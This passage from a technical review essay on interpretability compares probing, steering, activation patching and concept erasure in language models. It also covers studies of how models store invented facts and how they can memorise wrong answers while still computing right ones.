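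In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classification was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matched texts. The study supports the same concern in classifiers and in more models, though it calculated its directions by formula instead of training ordinary logistic probes.

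### A truth probe in Gemma

Even a probe direction that affects the model can mislead us about what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe in Gemma-2-9B that separates true statements from false ones. They asked the model to judge whether statements were true, but instructed it to answer incorrectly. Erasing the whole probe direction in layer 20 changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements, so the direction had some influence.

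They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states down into 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing latents that ranked highly on both measures changed up to 27% of answers (with a set of 54 latents). Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Tiwari and colleagues also compared sets of 16, averaged over five runs.

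| 16 latents removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe had more effect on the probe's score than the shared latents, which were high in both rankings, but less effect on the model's answers. The shared latents were chosen partly for their influence on the output, but this sensitivity alone doesn't explain the result, because the most sensitive latents changed the answers no more than the most aligned ones did. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other (12.2% for the shared latents and 8.5% for the probe-only ones).

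The first row suggests that ranking latents by alignment was flawed because it ignores how active they are. A closely aligned latent that is rarely active contributes little. The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B was the opposite case: it was weakly aligned with the S direction but strongly active. Similarly, a large probe weight means little if the vectors hardly vary in that direction.

The latents most aligned with a logistic probe also changed with the penalty, although accuracy on the training data was always at least 98%. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 30 latents most aligned with an unpenalised probe to the 30 most aligned with each penalised probe. The overlap (latents on both lists as a share of those on either) fell from 62% with the lightest penalty to 7% with the heaviest. Probes that are almost equally accurate can therefore lead to very different accounts of what the model uses.

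The experiment also doesn't show that the shared latents control honesty. Removing them mainly biased the model towards "False". In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Why did steering fail in Pythia?

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for when in training a readable direction begins to affect the output. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. It covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. Logistic probes could separate the labels almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

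Xun then added the probe direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden states and measured success as the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was in the right direction. About two of the 48 effects would cross the two-standard-deviation threshold by chance.

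Some of these null results probably occurred because the models couldn't yet do the task, and so may have had no mechanism for the direction to influence. After 1,000 steps, the outputs of the four models with full figures contained little information about the right answer, scoring between 0.52 and 0.65 on the same scale. Inability to do the task can't explain the later results, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model eventually reached 0.968 and the largest reached 0.909, and steering still had no detectable effect.

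Xun concludes that later layers use the probe direction less and less. The evidence is that the effect of the push fell relative to the typical size of the hidden state's component along that direction. In the largest model, this component grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, while the push kept a length of 1. The push therefore went from 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. Because the effect is divided by this growing component, the ratio would have fallen even if the model had remained equally sensitive to the direction.

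The edits may have been too small. No edit of length 1 changed the answer score by more than 0.016, or about 1.6% in the odds of the correct answer against its main alternative. In the largest model, even a random push typically changed the score by only 0.033, which suggests that a length of 1 is small compared with the whole hidden state. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, but the paper doesn't list the strengths.

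Other studies give the size of the push as a share of the hidden state's length, which makes it easier to judge. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used pushes of up to 25% of the average length, along a direction fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers. Moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive push changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports no consistent response to pushes of up to 8.6%. It also says that the model had given no truthful answers in that test beforehand, so the test could have detected only an increase.

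The choice of direction is another possible cause. Xun tried only the weights of logistic probes and random directions. This suited the study's aim of testing whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, but the results of Sadeghi and Becker suggest that the mean difference would have been more likely to work. The study also lacks a score from an untrained network, so the probes may have detected something in the prompts that the models never learned to use.

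A better direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights, the mean difference and directions trained on the outcome. None consistently improved success on held-out questions, but the evaluations were small, and one used only 12 tasks.

The Pythia results are therefore good evidence that small pushes along logistic probe weights do little, but weak evidence that the models ignore the information. A stronger test would take pairs of real inputs and swap their representations' components along the mean-difference direction, using the fully trained models that can do the tasks. The inputs would then determine the size of each edit. If the swap also had no effect, the size of the push and the choice of probe weights would be less likely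 to explain the Pythia results, although the models might still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

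## When does changing an embedding give a wrong answer?

The weak steering effects in Pythia may be false negatives, where an edit fails to reveal information that the model uses. An edit can also give a false positive, where the output changes as predicted even though the model does not normally produce its output that way. Both errors can happen even when the experimenter chooses a sensible direction and size for the edit.

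### Vectors the model would never produce

An edit is most informative about how a model normally works if the edited vector resembles those the model normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often produce vectors that don't. In their simplest proof, the normal vectors have two numbers each and fill a disc of radius r around zero. The vectors (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first number of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r). Each number is within its normal range, but the vector is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc that contains all the normal vectors.

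In tests on language models, three methods all produced vectors that differed measurably from the natural ones: shifting vectors by a mean difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

An edit that produces an unusual vector is not always harmful. If the next step multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit doesn't change the result. The edit is harmful when the unusual vector activates a normally inactive part of the network, which then produces the answer the experimenter expected. Grant and colleagues call this case "pernicious".

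### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

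Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and makes an interchange from the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The edit did not change h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined the size of the edit, and the change in h₂ altered the output. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1. The experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores its input.

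Transformers have room for many such pathways. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small compresses an internal vector of 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that vector cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names. They searched in one feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the hidden state after the same layer.

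The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the right name that each interchange removed. Above 100%, the average preference reverses.

| Part replaced | Feed-forward block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect came from the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole vector in that block slightly strengthened the right answer. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even larger effect, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the block has learned.

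### The reply from the developers of the search method

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test in the table's second row would also reject h₃ in the toy network, although both sides accept h₃ as a correct answer. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears.

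That figure depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as an interchange along the subspace that this vector spans, which requires scaling it to length 1. The scaled version gives the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, with no loss, although Wu and colleagues expect scaling to make the loss larger. Their broader point still holds, because neither version of the test can identify the misleading direction in the toy network. That direction also passes the scaled test, and in the unscaled test it loses 60% of its effect, less than the correct direction does.

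The toy network is also a poor guide to which direction is real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the same network is described in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction takes the role of h₃.

The second objection concerns GPT-2, where the interchange in the feed-forward block made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. However, the model's preference for the right name can shrink by half without changing its answer, for example when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters because several components share the task, and three shifts of that size would change the answer.

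The two groups mostly agree on the facts. Wu and colleagues accept that such directions will be common in feed-forward blocks, but see them as a feature of the geometry and not as an illusion. Their own search gave similar results, controlling the answer in 70% of cases from the hidden state and 4% from the feed-forward block. The result for the whole vector is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally rely on this block for the order of the names. The practical advice of Makelov and colleagues also still holds. They recommend searching in the hidden state, which collects everything the model has computed at that position, and confirming the result with other kinds of evidence.

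### How common are false successes?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added units stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After each edit, they switched the units off to determine whether a success had depended on them.

Measuring how far an edited vector lies from natural ones can mislead as a check for false successes. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that depended on the planted pathways, where guessing scores 0.5. The edited vectors behind these false successes tended to lie closer to the natural vectors than those behind genuine successes did.

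Liu and Chen propose checking later parts of the network instead. They repeat the run while keeping every later unit within the range it has when the model normally gives that answer, then measure how much of the preference disappears. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

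When the researchers trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mostly through planted pathways of the more visible kind. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range activity in individual units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in one setting, where the researchers had barred the search from the directions that carry the property. False successes therefore look rare in most of the unmodified models, but the test could have missed those that involve only unusual combinations of activity.

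### Spare copies and compensation

False negatives can occur when a model spreads information over several places. In the same GPT-2 task, Wu and colleagues examined the attention block that supplies most of the information about name order. Attention blocks consist of several heads that work in parallel. A direction in the block's combined output controlled the answer in about 48% of cases, but no direction within a single head controlled it in any. An experimenter who tested only individual heads would have concluded that none of them mattered.

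The edit can also cause other components to compensate for it. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that some normally inactive components take over when an experimenter disables an earlier one. The output may then hardly change, even though the model had been relying on the disabled component.

### Removing directions or keeping only those directions

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tested erasure on a task where they knew which information the answer requires. The model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and judges whether the first implies the second. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the surrounding sentence reverses the direction of the inference,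 as "not" does here.

The researchers applied amnesic probing to the final vector of several models related to BERT. In one version of RoBERTa-large, they erased each property in turn, then both together, and finally the correct answer.

| Information erased | Probe accuracy, before and after | Model accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% → 40.2% | 79.8% → 79.9% |
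| Direction of inference | 87.7% → 41.4% | 79.8% → 79.7% |
| Both properties | 64.5% → 20.5% | 79.8% → 80.1% |
| The correct answer | 78.1% → 40.6% | 79.8% → 78.2% |

The usual reasoning implies that the model used neither of the properties that determine the answer, which is hard to believe. The last row is even stranger, because the model almost certainly needs information about the answer in its final vector. Erasing the correct answer did lower the score of a second version of RoBERTa-large by 16.5 points, but erasing either property alone had almost no effect.

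Rozanova and colleagues then tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing: keeping only the directions that the probes found and removing everything else. Accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer, for the relation between the phrases, or for both properties together. It rose more slowly when they added those for the direction of inference, and not clearly faster than when they added random directions.

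The two edits can lead to different conclusions because removing directions tests whether they are necessary, while keeping only those directions tests whether they are sufficient. Suppose a vector stores the same property in two numbers, both equal to 1, and the model answers "yes" if their sum is positive. Removing the first number leaves a sum of 1, so the answer is still "yes" and the number looks irrelevant. Keeping only the first number also leaves a sum of 1, which shows that it is sufficient for the answer.

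This is more likely because a probe with two or three labels finds only a few directions at a time, while RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. Removing a few random directions also had no effect on the models, so the usual random control could not show whether the erasure was strong enough to matter. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the same problem affected the original amnesic probing study, in which erasing phrase boundaries removed few directions and did no harm.

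Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. After the researchers erased the correct answer, a new probe was right only 40.6% of the time, but the model's final classifier was right 78.2% of the time using the edited vectors. Those vectors must still have contained the answer in a form the probe failed to detect. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that erasure is complete.

Keeping only the probe's directions can also mislead, because accuracy tends to rise as the experimenter adds back more of the original vector, whichever directions are chosen. Random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes restored the model's full accuracy. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the probe's directions with many random sets. The edited vectors are also likely to lie far outside the normal range, since most of their content is missing.

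### When two properties are correlated

Erasure can also remove the wrong property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can give weight to a correlated property even when the target property alone would be enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because common training methods favour a boundary between the labels that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a second property also separates those examples, the probe can increase that distance by using it.

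In one of their examples, a model predicts a person's profession, and an experimenter wants to remove gender from its vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, where the sign of the first gives the profession and the sign of the second gives the gender.

| Person | Original vector | After erasing the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
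| 4 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone identifies everyone's gender. But for the two people nearest the boundary, 1 and 2, profession and gender have the same sign. The probe with the widest margin therefore weights the two numbers equally, with direction (1, 1)/√2. Erasing that direction removes the information about profession for persons 1 and 2 but leaves gender readable for persons 3 and 4. A second round of erasure, along the direction that still separates 3 from 4, would reduce every vector to (0, 0).

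Both kinds of error are possible here. A model that reads only the first number doesn't use gender, but it can no longer classify persons 1 and 2, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. A model that does use gender could still do so for persons 3 and 4. In experiments on three text tasks and a synthetic one, Kumar and colleagues found that iterative erasure removed more of the information needed for the main task as its correlation with the unwanted property increased, and that the classifier was eventually only guessing.

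Balancing the data so that the two properties vary independently removes the correlation that misleads the probe. This is easier when experimenters write the test sentences themselves than when they collect them from ordinary text.

### Which kinds of edit are more reliable?

Canby and colleagues point out that such criticisms rest on tests of linear erasure, and that other edits may do better. Their completeness and selectivity scores allow a direct comparison. Erasure doesn't give the property a new value for the validation probe to detect, so for a property with two values, completeness is measured by how close the probe's prediction is to 50:50.

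completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2 × distance between the validation probe's prediction and 50:50

For example, if a validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an erasure, the distance from 50:50 is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
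|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (iterative nullspace projection) | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three non-linear methods, which come from research on fooling classifiers, make small changes to a vector until a non-linear probe predicts the opposite value. They were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

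Replacement is therefore the better choice when the property has a clear opposite value. The size of its advantage is less certain, because Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes only on natural vectors. Those vectors include no examples of a noun without number, so a probe may give a confident answer even if the erasure has worked. The scores also don't measure whether an edited vector lies within the model's normal range, so a highly reliable edit could still activate a dormant pathway.

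More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. At most edit strengths, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to nearly zero. This fits the idea that BERT uses the subject's number, though these edits came after the last layer, where little computation remains.

### Does an effect carry over to other prompts?

Even a well-made edit shows only what happens on the prompts tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a hidden state makes the model refuse more often under the tested conditions, the change may still fail against a new way of tricking the model, and the model may have other routes to a refusal.

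The average effect over many prompts is also a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt. For example, the steering vectors worked on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on many samples. Joshi and colleagues treat what would have happened on a given prompt as a separate, harder question, because answering it requires assumptions about what else in the model would have stayed the same.

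The choice of prompts also limits which properties an experiment can distinguish. If every positive review in the test set is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, an edit that seems to change sentiment may be changing the topic. Adding positive reviews of restaurants would reveal the mistake, but adding more prompts of the same kind would not.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the theory of transportability, which studies when a causal effect found in one population will hold in another, might predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone edits the model. They propose this as research and don't test it. For now, experimenters have to try the edit on prompts that differ in the relevant ways. Makelov and colleagues did some of this by testing their directions on new names, objects and places, and on a new sentence template. Such tests can reveal a direction that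 works only for particular names, but all the test sentences posed the same kind of problem.

Changing the prompts can also change what counts as a normal vector. Liu and Chen set their planted units to stay inactive on the test prompts, but other text might activate them. A pathway that looks inactive in one experiment may therefore be part of the model's ordinary processing on other prompts.

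## Can a model store a fact and still fail to use it?

Researchers can test whether a result extends beyond the original cases by trying an edit on new prompts. They can also train a model on invented facts, so that they know exactly which questions are new to it. Experiments with invented facts show that a model can reproduce a fact word for word and still be unable to answer a question about it.

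### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A sixth fact, the city where the person worked, was determined by the employer. They described these people in six-sentence biographies, with one fact per sentence and openings such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In the basic version, each person had one biography, the facts always came in the same order, and the name appeared only in the first sentence.

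They trained a model with 124 million parameters only on the biographies of all the people. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a narrower task, with questions and answers about half of them. A typical question was "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the model on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but without any questions about them. Because the facts were random, the model could not infer them from what it had learned about other people.

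After 540 passes through the basic biographies, the model could predict the first token of each fact in the text with over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning could make its answers about the first half of the people almost perfect, but its accuracy on the other half was 9.7%. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed with every fine-tuning setting tested. The best result was 33% for birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

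Varying the biographies made a large difference. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy over all six kinds of question about the other half. The middle column shows how well a probe could predict the employer near the start of the biography.

| Biographies of each person | Probe accuracy for the employer, before the first fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | about 2% | 9.7% |
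| One, in a random order | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The amount of training was the same each time, so the extra biographies did not simply give the model more practice with each person. Changing the order of each person's facts helped more than changing the wording, as long as the facts appeared in several orders.

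### Where the probes found the facts

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two kinds of probe on the models before fine-tuning. Both read the last layer's hidden states.

In one probe, the researchers chose six positions in the biography text, each just before one of the facts, and trained linear classifiers at each position to predict the facts still to come. With one biography per person in the standard order, the classifiers could barely predict the employer until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. That jump is expected, since the model has to predict the employer at that point. The low accuracy at earlier positions suggests that the model had learned to get the employer from the whole preceding text, roughly "born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT, so works at Meta", and not from the name. A question gives only the name, so the model can't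 get the employer this way when answering one.

When the model was trained on five shuffled biographies of each person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. The model could no longer rely on the university coming before the employer, but the name always came first.

The 21.4% in the table overstates how much the model had linked to the name. In a sixth of shuffled biographies, the employer is the first fact, so the model is about to write it. Those cases alone would produce a score of about 17%.

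In another experiment, the researchers shuffled three pairs of sentences but kept the order within each pair fixed. For example, the university always came before the major. The probes then predicted the major much better once the text had given the university, even though the two facts were unrelated. This supports the idea that the model had tied some facts to each other instead of to the person.

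The other probe receives only the person's full name, between a start token and an end token, and predicts the six facts from the hidden state at the end token. Its accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new questions. Fine-tuning worked only when the probe could predict the facts from the name alone. The same relationship held in a model similar to BERT, which reads text in both directions.

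### Does the embedding change add knowledge?

Neither probe is strictly linear, because each comes with a small trainable change to the embedding layer. For each token, the change has the form

new embedding = old embedding + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵣvᵣ

The directions v₁ to vᵣ are shared by all tokens, but each token has its own amounts a₁ to aᵣ. The text probe uses r = 2 and the name probe uses r = 16. The rest of the model stays frozen. Training determines the direction and size of this perturbation, which is meant to adapt the model to an unfamiliar input or task. For example, the model had never been given a name on its own as input.

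The name probe changes the model's embeddings using about 816,000 trainable parameters, enough to memorise many facts about the people it was trained on. It couldn't supply facts about anyone else, because the researchers assigned facts independently of names. Learning how to shift the embedding of "Anya" for one person doesn't help predict where another Anya was born. If a probe is accurate about people outside its training set, the facts must come from the frozen part of the model.

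The low scores support the same conclusion. The probes allowed the same kind of change to the models trained on single biographies, but it did not make their facts readable. Raising r from 2 to 4 for the text probe, or from 16 to 64 for the name probe, made little difference. Adding small trainable changes to the attention blocks for the text probe also made little difference.

But the altered embedding passes through all twelve layers, so a high score shows what the model can produce when its input is slightly adjusted, not what was already readable in its normal hidden state. The name probe is also quite similar to the fine-tuning it predicts, which adjusted the embeddings and parts of the attention blocks, so we should expect some agreement between the two. Allen-Zhu and Li did not edit the hidden state at the name to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence that the fine-tuned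 model retrieves facts from there is a correlation across differently trained models. The correlation is still strong evidence, because they controlled the training text that made the difference.

### Ways to avoid the failure

Adding questions to the original training can also fix the problem, without rewriting every biography. When the researchers mixed in questions about half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person in the standard order. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

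They also added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each in a random order, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The probes showed that the facts about these people were now tied more directly to their names. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead did not help. How a model stores a fact therefore depends partly on how it has learned to store similar facts about other people.

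### What later studies found

Later experiments support the importance of varied text, but suggest that its benefit depends on the kind of variety and how the model is trained. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used a similar set of biographies and found that random order and some variety in wording were crucial. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that too little variety can impair generalisation even without fine-tuning. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of text fixed and found that reformulating the ideas helped more than paraphrasing the sentences. Paraphrasing helped only when the model processed few examples at each training step.

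Even when a model stores facts under a person's name, it can't always use them. In a follow-up, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models were good at retrieving a person's facts but struggled to classify them, such as by saying whether a number was even or odd. When given a fact and asked for the person, the models were almost always wrong.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) most strongly challenges Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion that no fine-tuning may be able to make facts learned by rote usable. The researchers made Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that had already learned ordinary language, memorise invented pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] initially had no meaning. They then fine-tuned the model on half of the pairs, replacing [X] with a meaningful phrase, such as a question about someone's mother. After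 a single pass, accuracy on the remaining pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.36 for meaningful phrases before the fine-tuning. Seven other models also improved substantially.

So facts learned in one fixed form can become usable, though this may not conflict with the biography results. In these pairs the answer comes almost directly after the name, so the model has no earlier facts to rely on, much as with the birth dates in the biographies. The marker was also necessary, because when the model memorised the pairs without it, fine-tuning did not carry over to the other pairs.

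Much larger models show a similar gap between storing and retrieving. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using the models' answers rather than probes. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

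The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it succeeded in at least one of two tries, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four tests. But a model can also fail to produce an answer that it favours by other measures. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on 7.2% of questions, on average, models never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although they scored it above every wrong one.

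### A right answer behind a memorised wrong one

In the biography experiments, the model stores a fact but cannot retrieve it from the question. A model can also work out the right answer and then give a wrong one. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) produced this deliberately in *Reason to Rote* by training small transformers on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong.

One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The training data might include "3012+2473=7143", although the correct sum is 5485. The other task was to answer questions about invented relationships. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen, but for some questions the training data gave another name. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also answered nearly all new questions correctly.

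Early in training, the addition model gave the correct sums even for examples labelled with wrong answers, although it had never been trained on those sums. It memorised the wrong answers only later. Du and colleagues then checked whether the finished models still computed the correct sums.

For addition, a trained probe could do well by memorising which leading digits go together. Du and colleagues therefore also used the logit lens, which needs no training and compares a hidden state from an earlier layer with the model's own output vectors. In layer 2 of 4, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. One layer later, the logit lens gave the correct digit for about 0% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 100%.

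For relationships, a linear probe on layer 5 of 8 found the correct person for just over 30% of the wrongly labelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. The probe had only about 256 training examples, with 20 possible answers and vectors of 256 numbers, so its score may underestimate how often the layer encoded the correct person.

The interventions suggest that the memorised answers depend on the ordinary computation:

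- Du and colleagues erased the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the hidden states. A model that had simply memorised the final answer would not need to know about Drew. Yet the erasure substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answer, especially in layer 2, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The control was weak, since it removed one random direction, while the erasure could remove up to 20 in each of several rounds.
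- They disabled the attention heads that were most important for correct reasoning. This greatly reduced the models' ability to answer new questions but had a milder effect on memorised answers. The researchers conclude that a memorised answer draws on many parts of the input and not on a single look-up.
- They replaced the activity of the addition model's feed-forward blocks with activity from an earlier version of the model, saved before it had memorised the errors. Its preference for the memorised answers fell sharply, while accuracy on new sums was 100%.

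The last test is the most convincing, because it removes the memorised answer and leaves the ability to add. The underlying changes can be small. For 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums stayed broadly the same. Given only the first digit of the correct sum, the model also completed the rest correctly almost every time.

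So a model that gives a wrong answer, even consistently, may still have the general ability. These were small models trained from scratch on narrow tasks. A model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, also trained from scratch, went from a right answer to a wrong one in the addition task as well.

### Cause and effect in hidden states

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary pretrained models, using 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense read the direction of cause and effect from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes/no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

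The two figures may not measure the same thing. Each question also had a reversed version, which asked whether B causes A instead of whether A causes B. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincides with the form of the question, so the probe may be detecting whether the question is reversed. They therefore rely more on a stricter test, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On that test, the probe and the yes/no answers were both right every time in Qwen2.5-14B, so the gap disappeared. The probes also depended on wording, with an average accuracy of 0.672 when trained on one phrasing and tested on another.

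Ding and Zhang intervened in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, using the direction along which the hidden states for a question and its reversal differ most.

| Change to the hidden state | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction | The difference between the model's predictions for a question and its reversal shrinks by 96.3% |
| Remove a random direction | That difference changes by less than 1% |
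| Set the value along the direction to the average for common-sense questions | Accuracy goes from 50.0% to 51.2% |
| Replace the whole vector with one from a common-sense question | 57.1% of wrong answers become right |
| Replace the whole vector with one from a random question | 31.0% of wrong answers become right |

Ding and Zhang take the first result as evidence that the model uses the direction to compare the two questions. But removing the main difference between two vectors makes them more alike, and after the last layer the model only has to convert them into predictions, so the predictions will almost certainly become more alike too, whatever the direction represents. Another method, designed to remove all linearly readable information about the label, reduced the difference by only 21.6%. This suggests that much of what Ding and Zhang removed had little to do with cause and effect.

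Swapping the value had no detectable effect, but the edit was small because the averages for the two kinds of question differed by only about half a standard deviation. A larger edit didn't help either. With 80 questions, the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points.

Replacing the whole vector is even harder to interpret. At the end of the last layer, this vector alone determines the next token, so the model gives the answer it would have given to the other question. The 57.1% is therefore how often that answer happened to be right for both questions.

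*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives a clearer example of a readable direction that does not control the answer. In Minerva-7B, a probe separated true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy. In 25 cases where the model had given a false answer, removing the probe's direction never restored the true one, while removing the direction associated with the false answer's token restored it in 11.

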